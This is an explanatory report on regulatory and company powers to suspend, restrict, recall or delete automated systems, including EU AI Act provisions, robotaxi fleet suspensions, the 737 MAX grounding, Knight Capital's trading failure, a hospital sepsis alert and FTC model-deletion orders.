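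Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The hiring software is simple to halt because applications can wait. An off switch alone might not meet the requirement for a system that controls a power grid, because the grid has to keep running.

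Under Article 20, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must act as soon as it has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules. It can correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and must inform the businesses that use it. The first decision therefore falls to the company that is best placed to know about the fault but also has the most to lose from disabling the product.

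Article 79 of the EU AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, intervene when a system presents a risk. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law requires it. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system.

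The Act gives the European Commission separate powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and often underlie other companies' products. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the matter with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

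A model recall could have much wider effects than a vehicle recall. If thousands of services send their requests to one company's servers, switching off the model there would immediately disable the part of each service that relies on it. But if people have downloaded the model, the company has no reliable way to disable their copies. The article also does not require deletion, which American regulators have ordered in some cases.

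The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 20. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

### Deactivating weapons

The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for artificial intelligence in 2020 and repeated them in Directive 3000.09, its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. One principle requires engineers to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off.

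A weapon can disengage without shutting down completely. A drone that breaks off an attack, for example, still needs working flight software to get home. If the drone has lost its radio link, nobody can send it the command to disengage, so the directive also requires weapons to stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander has set. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or seek further instructions.

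The requirement applies to the department's own systems. It does not give outside regulators the right to order a weapon disabled, and the military decides whether to return a disabled weapon to service. Engineers must retest a changed system before the department can rely on it.

The table sets out the main powers and the position as of November 2026.

| Regime | Who can order or start disabling | What it reaches | Before return | Status |
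|---|---|---|---|---|
| California permits | Motor vehicle department | Affected vehicles and features, or conditions of use | Company shows how it dealt with the problem; department accepts this | Approved April 2026; phased in |
| California emergencies | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | Fleet in an area, or one car | Area order expires; no set procedure for an immobilised car | In force since July 2026 |
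| Britain | Transport secretary | Authorised vehicles and features; notices and fines reach companies | Suspension ends, or company gains a new authorisation | Passed 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| Germany | Technical supervisor; approval authorities | One car's driving function; vehicle approval or operating area | Supervisor clears the car to continue; authority restores any lost approval | In force since July 2021 |
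| EU vehicle approval | Car itself for an MRM; national authorities and Commission for a recall | One car, or a vehicle type | Cause of the stop has gone; defect corrected after a recall | In force |
| UN driving systems regulation | National authorities would act on approvals | Approved vehicle types | Depends on the approval rules | Not yet in force |
| China's draft standard | Car itself when communication or remote help fails | One car | Depends on the final standard | Draft by June 2026 |
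| AI Act, high-risk systems | Human overseer, provider or national authority | System in use or in the supply chain | System meets the requirements | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Model and, indirectly, services that use it | Provider meets the Commission's conditions | Powers apply since August 2026 |
| US Defense Department | Operators and commanders | Deployed military system or function | Military decision; new tests if the system changes | Directive issued in 2023 |

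## Suspensions, restrictions and recalls of robotaxi fleets

Between October 2023 and November 2026, authorities in the United States and China barred robotaxi companies from running driverless cars, using freeways or, reportedly, expanding. The companies imposed other limits on themselves. The cases differ in how much of the service stopped, who decided, and what had to happen before the cars could return.

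### Cruise's driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, which normally triggered a move out of the lane.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that the video Cruise first showed its officials ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later reported that a poor internet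 connection had probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

The first ground concerns safety. The second is largely a sanction for failing to give an honest account of the dragging, so even a perfect repair would not have resolved it. If the account had been honest, the safety ground would still have applied.

In practice, the two grounds overlap. The department relies on companies for video and data, so it cannot judge how dangerous a car is if the company leaves out the worst part of a crash. Withholding evidence therefore gives the department reason to be cautious as well as to punish the company.

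Cruise later paid $112,500 in a settlement with California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors. All three payments were sanctions for what the company had told officials about the crash and did not take any cars off the road.

Testing with a safety driver stayed legal in California, so the same decision model could keep driving as long as a person was ready to brake. This makes sense as a safety measure because the person in the seat reduces the danger. Cruise went further than the order required, halting its driverless cars nationwide two days later and its supervised driving in mid-November.

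Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay in place after a collision of this kind. The repair took weeks, but the driverless permits were still suspended when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, more than 13 months after the order. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the business. The suspension was not the only reason for the closure, but it probably made the cost harder to bear because the cars earned no fares.

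### Wuhan and the permit freeze

Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan was out of operation from 1 April 2026, the day after about 100 of its cars stalled. It reportedly resumed in outlying districts in August.

Starting on quieter roads limits the harm if the cars stall again, because other drivers have more room and are moving more slowly. These roads are also an easier test than the elevated ring roads where passengers got stuck in March, so a few good months in the suburbs would be weak evidence that Apollo Go's cars can pull over safely on an expressway after losing their connection.

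Baidu had not published the cause of the failure or the details of its repairs, so it is unclear what the company had to prove before returning.

Chinese authorities also reportedly stopped issuing new permits to all robotaxi companies, including those whose cars had not stalled. Such a freeze stops companies from expanding but need not affect the cars they already run. It makes sense as a safety measure if regulators suspect that other companies' cars share the weakness, such as needing a cloud connection to pull over. If the fault was unique to Baidu, the freeze held back its competitors without making existing cars safer.

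It is unclear whether the freeze was still in place at the end of November 2026. Apollo Go's return to Wuhan does not show that it had ended, because a company may be able to resume an existing service without a new permit.

### Waymo's flood recall

Waymo's flood recall began after an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. The flood swept the car away, and nobody was injured (The Washington Times, 2026). The car had detected the water, but Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

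Waymo's interim restriction barred the cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days after the incident, the company's Safety Board decided to recall them. The recalled cars could keep carrying passengers in dry weather.

The restriction relied on weather alerts and map changes, and it failed within about a month. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas on 21 May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. San Antonio had already lost service once that spring, and earlier in May Electrek (2026) had expected rides to resume there within days, after Waymo reviewed its flood monitoring.

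A weather alert usually covers a wide area and may come after a street has already flooded. If alerts arrived in time for nine floods out of ten, the restriction would remove about 90 per cent of the danger, but the cars would still have the original fault when they reached the tenth. Pausing service across the whole city avoids this problem because nobody has to know which streets are flooded, but it also takes cars off thousands of dry streets.

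### The spring construction-zone recall

Waymo had a separate problem on freeways at the same time. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in six events on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

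On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. The company said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better cameras alone would not have helped in the second case, because the error was in how the software weighed the hazards.

A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving again after meeting on 19 May. SFist reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The cars continued to use ordinary streets there, so Waymo had restricted their operational design domain (ODD) rather than suspended the service.

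In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems to update their software. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June.

The length of the pause depends on what counts as a return. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June, 37 days after the committee's meeting, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on 29 July, which would make the pause 71 days. Waymo may have driven without paying passengers between those dates, or returned in stages. It needed no published approval from an outside body on either date.

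### California's freeway order

The repair did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or an injury.

California issued its order partly because three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to use the shoulder to pass police who were driving ahead of traffic to slow it down. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

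Waymo again tried a narrower restriction first. On 6 November it changed the conditions in which its cars were allowed to drive, to keep them away from closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites the company's federal filing. Three days later, three more cars drove into a coned-off construction area.

Like the flood restriction, this one worked only if somebody knew the trigger's location in advance. That is possible for planned roadworks, which can be put on a map, but not for a line of police cars slowing traffic. A ban on all freeways is much cruder, but it works without warning because the map already shows which roads are freeways.

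The DMV imposed such a ban on 11 November and called the driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports the department's point that the new incidents happened after the restrictions and repairs that followed the events of 18 May. The order is a safety measure because the department's public explanation, unlike the Cruise order, does not accuse the company of hiding anything.

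The order applies to the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It therefore appears to still allow freeway tests with a driver, as the Cruise suspension did. Kelety quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that such tests are continuing, but does not name the states. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) mentions only that the company may run them outside California.

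Waymo also withdrew its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California has no authority there. Those cars have the same driving software, so Waymo would have struggled to explain why they were safe in Arizona but not in California. The service continued on ordinary streets everywhere. Waymo has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

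On 19 November the company filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. As an interim remedy, the company withdrew its cars from freeways, a change that reached every car on 11 November. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, the cars were still barred from freeways and a permanent remedy was still in development.

The other recall did not take anything out of service. It followed a collision in May, in which a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, lost track of the officer behind passing vehicles and drove on because its software had not retained the instruction to stop. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo completed the software update for this recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

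### Fleet counts and city lists

Press reports give rounded figures for Waymo's recalls, such as "more than 3,000" or "3,800". The federal filings are more exact, but each covers a different group of driving systems.

| Recall | Systems | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Fifth generation, with software from before November 2024 |
| Floods, spring 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations, capable of driverless operation |
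| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, capable of driverless freeway operation |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives the earliest figure. The table shows that Waymo's fleet has grown a great deal, but it does not measure that growth precisely. None of the figures shows how many cars were on the road at a given moment, because some are always charging or under repair.

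The filings define recalls by equipment and software, not by city, so they can't confirm a list of cities. Electrek described the flood recall as covering all of Waymo's operating cities and named six: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, San Antonio and Atlanta. That list omitted Houston and Dallas, where Waymo suspended service later the same month, and Miami, which was part of its May freeway pause. By November Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, and offered freeway rides in five of them, the four on SFist's list plus Austin.

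### What a company must show before its cars return

California will lift the freeway restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not published the standard Waymo must meet or a timetable.

A description of new software would be weak proof that it works. Waymo's June filing describes the update's purpose but gives no test results. The company's counts are not encouraging. It recorded at least 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the update, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. The cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, in which case the rate per mile fell, but nobody outside the company can tell without the mileage.

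Waymo's software update of late 2025 may also have failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA began asking about this in November, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

Proving a repair by road testing alone would be slow. In a hypothetical case, the regulator wants Waymo's cars to enter a closed lane less than once in 2 million freeway miles. By a statistical rule of thumb, n miles without an incident show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate per mile is below about 3 ÷ n. Waymo would therefore need about 6 million miles without an incident, which would take 100 test cars 300 days if each covered 200 freeway miles a day with a driver on board.

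Staged closures are quicker because every run tests the behaviour in question. After 300 correct responses in a row, the same rule puts the failure rate below about 1 per cent, but only for closures like those in the test. Three hundred runs with neat rows of cones would not show how the car handles a police officer weaving across three lanes. The department could ask for a mixture of layouts, including some the company has not seen beforehand, and then reopen a few freeways before the rest.

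California's order does not apply to Waymo in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so the company could return to freeways there sooner. Doing so would provide the road evidence that California lacks, but it would put road workers in those cities at risk.

The table compares the cases as they stood on 30 November 2026.

| Case and trigger | Who acted | What stopped | What kept running | Condition for return | Duration |
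|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023: pedestrian dragged; video withheld | California DMV, then Cruise | Driverless cars in California, then nationwide | Supervised testing, until Cruise stopped it | Satisfy the department about the deficiencies | Over 13 months, until the service closed |
| Wuhan, April 2026: about 100 cars stalled | Roles of Baidu and the authorities unclear | Apollo Go's service in the city | Service elsewhere not covered by the Wuhan halt | Unclear | About four months, then a partial return |
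| China's permit freeze, 2026: followed the Wuhan stall | Chinese authorities, reportedly | New permits for all firms | Services with existing permits | Unclear | Unclear whether it has ended |
| Waymo, April 2026: car entered floodwater | Waymo | Driving where flood risk was high; later, all service in four cities | Service elsewhere in suitable weather | Permanent repair for the recall; Waymo's own decision for each city | City pauses varied |
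| Waymo, May 2026: cars entered construction zones | Waymo | Freeway driving | Ordinary streets | New software and Waymo's own approval | 37 or 71 days |
| Waymo, November 2026: cars entered closed lanes; one tried to pass police | California DMV and Waymo | Driverless freeway operation in all markets | Ordinary streets; tests with a driver | Department accepts the repair in California; Waymo decides elsewhere | 19 days so far |

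### Does a suspension reduce harm?

Taking a faulty fleet off the road prevents the crashes it would have caused. But many of its passengers will then travel in cars with human drivers, who also crash. The net effect on the number of crashes is

change = miles × (share driven by humans instead × human crash rate − system crash rate).

The following inputs are for illustration.

| Input | Value | Basis |
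|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles per week | 2 million | Assumption |
| Share driven by humans instead | 80 per cent | Assumption |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 4 | Assumption |
| Injury crashes per million miles, driverless system | 0.72 | The assumed human rate, less the 82 per cent reduction that Waymo claims |

If a robotaxi fleet that drives 2 million miles a week were suspended, human drivers would cover 1.6 million miles in its place and have 6.4 injury crashes. The driverless cars would have had 1.44, so the suspension would add about five injury crashes a week.

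The 82 per cent figure reported by Potter is the only published input, and it comes from a company with an interest in the result. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but that comparison is with Waymo's own past, not with human drivers.

The calculation is less sensitive to the assumed human crash rate than it looks. If r is the reduction that the driverless system achieves, the formula becomes

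change = miles × human crash rate × (share driven by humans instead − (1 − r)).

A human rate of 2 instead of 4 would halve the answer but not change its sign. Only the last bracket determines whether a suspension adds or prevents crashes. With an 82 per cent reduction, a suspension adds crashes if human drivers replace more than 18 per cent of the miles.

| Reduction achieved by the system | Share driven by humans instead | Change in injury crashes per week |
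|---|---|---|
| 82 per cent | 80 per cent | +5.0 |
| 82 per cent | 40 per cent | +1.8 |
| 82 per cent | 10 per cent | −0.6 |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | +2.4 |
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 0 |
| None | 80 per cent | −1.6 |

The share is hard to estimate. Some passengers would walk, take a train or stay at home, which lowers it, but a human-driven replacement taxi may travel a long way empty to reach its passenger, which raises it.

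The system's rate must also come from the software version that the regulator is considering suspending. An excellent record from earlier versions is of little help if the latest update introduced a fault. In the example, a suspension would reduce the number of injury crashes only if the new version's injury rate exceeded 3.2 per million miles, more than four times the old rate. A regulator may have to decide before the new version has driven enough miles to measure its rate.

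Under California's "imminent hazard" test, regulators assess the danger from a company's operations without comparing it to the danger from whatever would replace them. This makes the test usable in an emergency, when nobody has the figures for that comparison, but it also means that an order can satisfy the law and still increase total injuries.

### Road workers and freeway bans

The formula counts every injury crash equally, regardless of who is hurt or how badly. For the closed lanes, this obscures the risk to road workers, the people in most danger. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about two a week. If one in 500 such incidents injured a road worker (another invented figure), there would be about one injury every five years, which is very few compared with five extra injury crashes a week.

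Yet the risk would fall on a small group of road workers, who gain almost nothing from the service while they are on the job. A car that hits a worker at freeway speed is also far more likely to kill them than a low-speed bump is to kill a passenger. A regulator could reasonably refuse to trade the workers' safety for fewer minor injuries among everyone else.

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left them on ordinary streets, so it did not have to make that trade-off. Passengers can still choose a driverless car, so most of any safety benefit remains. But Engadget notes that losing the freeways could change routes and the length of rides. The ban may therefore cause some crashes, because trips could be rerouted onto streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians.

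Suppose that the cars replace 100,000 freeway miles a week with 120,000 miles on streets, and that their injury crash rates are 0.3 per million miles on freeways and 0.8 on streets. All four figures are invented. The ban then adds

0.12 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.066 injury crashes a week,

or one about every 15 weeks. This is a tiny increase compared with suspending the entire service. If some passengers switch to human drivers who take the freeway, the figure will be different again.

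### Rare disasters

A fleet's past crash rate is also a poor guide to kinds of crash it has not yet had. In its 2023 recall filing, Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a collision like the October one, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would have one every 5 to 50 weeks, so it could drive for most of a year before the fault caused such a collision.

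Faults in a shared model can be rarer and much worse. Suppose that each week there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a failure across the fleet that injures 500 people on the same day, all of whom need hospital treatment. The expected harm is half an injury a week, which is small compared with the five extra crashes from a suspension. But the failure would happen only about once in 19 years on average, and until then the fleet's record would contain no sign of it.

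## Cases from aviation, trading, medicine and software

The Boeing 737 MAX had a rare fault of this kind. The airliner entered service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months before the first crash. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The same automatic function had pushed the nose down in both crashes.

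### The function that grounded the 737 MAX

The function is called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. When the nose points steeply into the airflow, as it does before a stall, the engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensates by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the pilot has to pull harder, and it should never operate in normal flight.

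The original MCAS software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. A pilot could counter the movement with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. After several pushes, pulling on the column could no longer raise the nose.

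After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA left MCAS switched on and ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure. The procedure relied on two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, after which the pilots had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

How well the cut-out switches worked as a fallback depended on the circumstances. The European aviation regulator's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (EASA, 2021) describes a flight by the Lion Air aircraft on the day before it crashed. After three automatic nose-down movements, the crew used the switches and landed safely. The switches stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down again but did not reverse its earlier movements. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also used them, but could not move the stabiliser by hand.

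China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the day after the second crash, and the European regulator suspended flights the day after that. The FAA waited until 13 March, two days after China, when further evidence from satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the two accidents.

### Why regulators did not simply remove MCAS

Removing MCAS from the Boeing 737 MAX seems like the obvious repair, since EASA's flight tests found that the aircraft remains stable and can land safely without it. Some people who commented on the FAA's repair plan, published in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), wanted MCAS removed.

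The FAA replied that an aircraft has to meet two tests. It must satisfy all the handling rules when everything is working, which the MAX does only with MCAS. It must also be able to fly on and land after a failure, which the MAX can do without MCAS. The agency compared MCAS to an engine on a twin-engined airliner, which must be able to land on one engine but may not be sold with only one.

Occasional failures of MCAS would matter much less often than its permanent removal. Suppose, using invented figures, that MCAS fails on one flight in 10,000, and that a pilot gets into a position where it would help on one flight in 100,000. If the two events are independent, a pilot would need MCAS and find it had failed on one flight in a billion. If Boeing removed MCAS altogether, a pilot would need it and not have it on one flight in 100,000.

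The critics' concern was still valid, because MCAS had contributed to 346 deaths while correcting a handling problem at the edge of normal flight. Keeping it was reasonable only if Boeing could make its failures harmless.

Removing MCAS would also have left other faults in place. EASA's investigators looked for everything that could drive the stabiliser the wrong way and found that damage to one bundle of wires could do it. The American review found that a very unlikely computer failure could also do this.

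### What Boeing changed, and how long it took

If two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the new software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Mechanics must repair the fault before the next flight. Several commenters asked for a third sensor so that MCAS could keep working after one failed. The FAA refused because the aircraft doesn't need MCAS to land, so in Stolte and colleagues' terms, MCAS itself only has to be fail-safe.

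MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time it rises too high, and the pilot can always overcome that push with the control column. Each flight computer also checks the other's commands to the stabiliser. Boeing separated the wiring and revised or added eight emergency procedures. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and airlines had to test the sensors and make a check flight in each stored aircraft before returning it to service.

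The US grounding lasted 616 days, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* reported that American Airlines planned some flights for late December 2020, and United and Southwest for early 2021. European flights could not resume until 27 January 2021, when EASA's directive (2021) took effect.

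The work went beyond repairing MCAS. Outside experts were reviewing proposed changes to MCAS in spring 2019. Boeing later submitted a new design that used two flight computers at once, and tests of how that design handled failures continued until August 2020. The FAA reports that its own staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the work.

When the MAX returned to service in Europe, EASA barred it from certain approaches that require very precise navigation, because simulator tests had not fully supported their safety after a sensor failure. This was a partial restriction, like California's freeway order against Waymo. Unlike California, the FAA published its proposed conditions for the aircraft's return and received about 230 comments.

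### Knight Capital removes the wrong code

On 1 August 2012, an automated order router at the stockbroker Knight Capital malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The router decided where to send customers' share orders and split large orders into smaller ones. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

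The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already bought or sold, and they did not retest the function. Without the count, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It was supposed to replace old code called Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

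When trading opened, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth interpreted the same marker as an instruction to run Power Peg and sent orders without stopping, which produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and customers' orders were still arriving with the marker, so they began to malfunction like the eighth.

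The rollback failed because it restored the servers' earlier software while incoming orders still arrived in their new form. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges instead would have stopped the faulty orders, whatever their cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to do this.

From about 8 am, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Once trading began, managers saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

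An automatic limit would have stopped the router much faster than a person. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by nearly $150 million a minute, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds.

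Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm repaired that system without asking whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. Waymo's restrictions around known freeway closures were similarly narrow.

### Limits and kill functions in trading

The rule that Knight broke was already in force. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls designed to reject erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The SEC requires these controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, subject to some exceptions. Knight paid $12 million, under 3 per cent of what it had already lost, to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

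European law also requires a kill function: under Article 12 of *Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of an EU regulation that Britain has kept, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU markets regulator ESMA, describes this as an emergency measure. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so it could cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

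A kill function cannot undo a completed trade. Knight's faulty orders turned into trades quickly, so cancelling the unexecuted ones after half an hour would have left the firm with most of its losses. Cancelling orders also helps little if the program keeps sending new ones. Controls that reject orders before they reach the market are therefore the more important protection, and the kill function is a backup.

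The exchange can provide a further backup. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, in the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator, lets a trading venue cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

Any of these controls can fail unnoticed if nobody uses it for years. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, therefore includes checking that automatic blocks trigger when an order exceeds the limit.

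### A sepsis alert in Michigan

Hospitals use software to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

The model began raising too many false alarms because the hospital's patients had changed, although the software was the same. Before the pandemic, a fever in hospital was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but Covid-19 brought in many patients who had a fever for another reason. In driving-system terms, the hospital had left the model's operational design domain (ODD). The model could not detect this, so the hospital's committee for clinical AI had to decide whether to disable it.

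*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent around the start of the pandemic, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 per cent. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled, at a time when nurses and doctors had little attention to spare.

Clinicians already had a fallback when the alert was switched off, because they had continued to look for sepsis through examinations, blood tests and routine measurements such as temperature and blood pressure. The alert had also helped less than its users might have hoped. In an earlier evaluation at the same hospital, covering 2018 and 2019, Wong and colleagues found that the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

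Neither pandemic study measured whether patients did better or worse after the alert was switched off. The case shows that a hospital can remove a decision aid quickly if its staff still do the underlying work. Removing one that had replaced the staff would be much harder.

### Cancelled public systems

Governments also use software to help decide whom to investigate for fraud or which families need attention from social workers. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab counted 61 such systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused.

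Agencies most often gave up a system because they doubted it worked. Protests, critical press reports and legal action also contributed, and many cancellations had more than one cause. The count does not show how often public systems fail, because nobody knows how many are in use and an agency can drop one without announcing it.

Cancelling a system does not correct the decisions it has already produced. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment from people whose real earnings had been uneven. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. In May 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. Staff had to trace hundreds of thousands of cases to make the repayments.

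### Orders to destroy a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy models, usually because of how the companies obtained their data rather than because of a fault in the models' decisions.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial data it had taken from users without their consent. It also had to delete any facial recognition model it had developed with users' photos or videos, which it could have kept if the settlement had covered only the photos.

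In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The agency alleged that they had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Under a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and could not use facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. The ban reached further than the deletion because it would have applied even if Rite Aid had bought a better system from another company.

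It is hard to check that a company has complied with a deletion order. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution gives managers a strong reason to comply, but it does not prove that they did. An inspector could search the company's servers and find nothing even though an engineer had kept a copy. A company could also train a new model on the old one's answers, and the new model might contain no file from the original.

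### AI services withdrawn in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 model for about 18 days. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal model that worked on long tasks and then restored it in a limited form.

Suspending a public model interrupts its customers' services. Customers can prepare by testing a second model in advance, although a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Pausing an internal model mainly delays the developer's own staff. The developer can return the model to a few tasks first and watch it there before giving it more.

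### What carries over to vehicles

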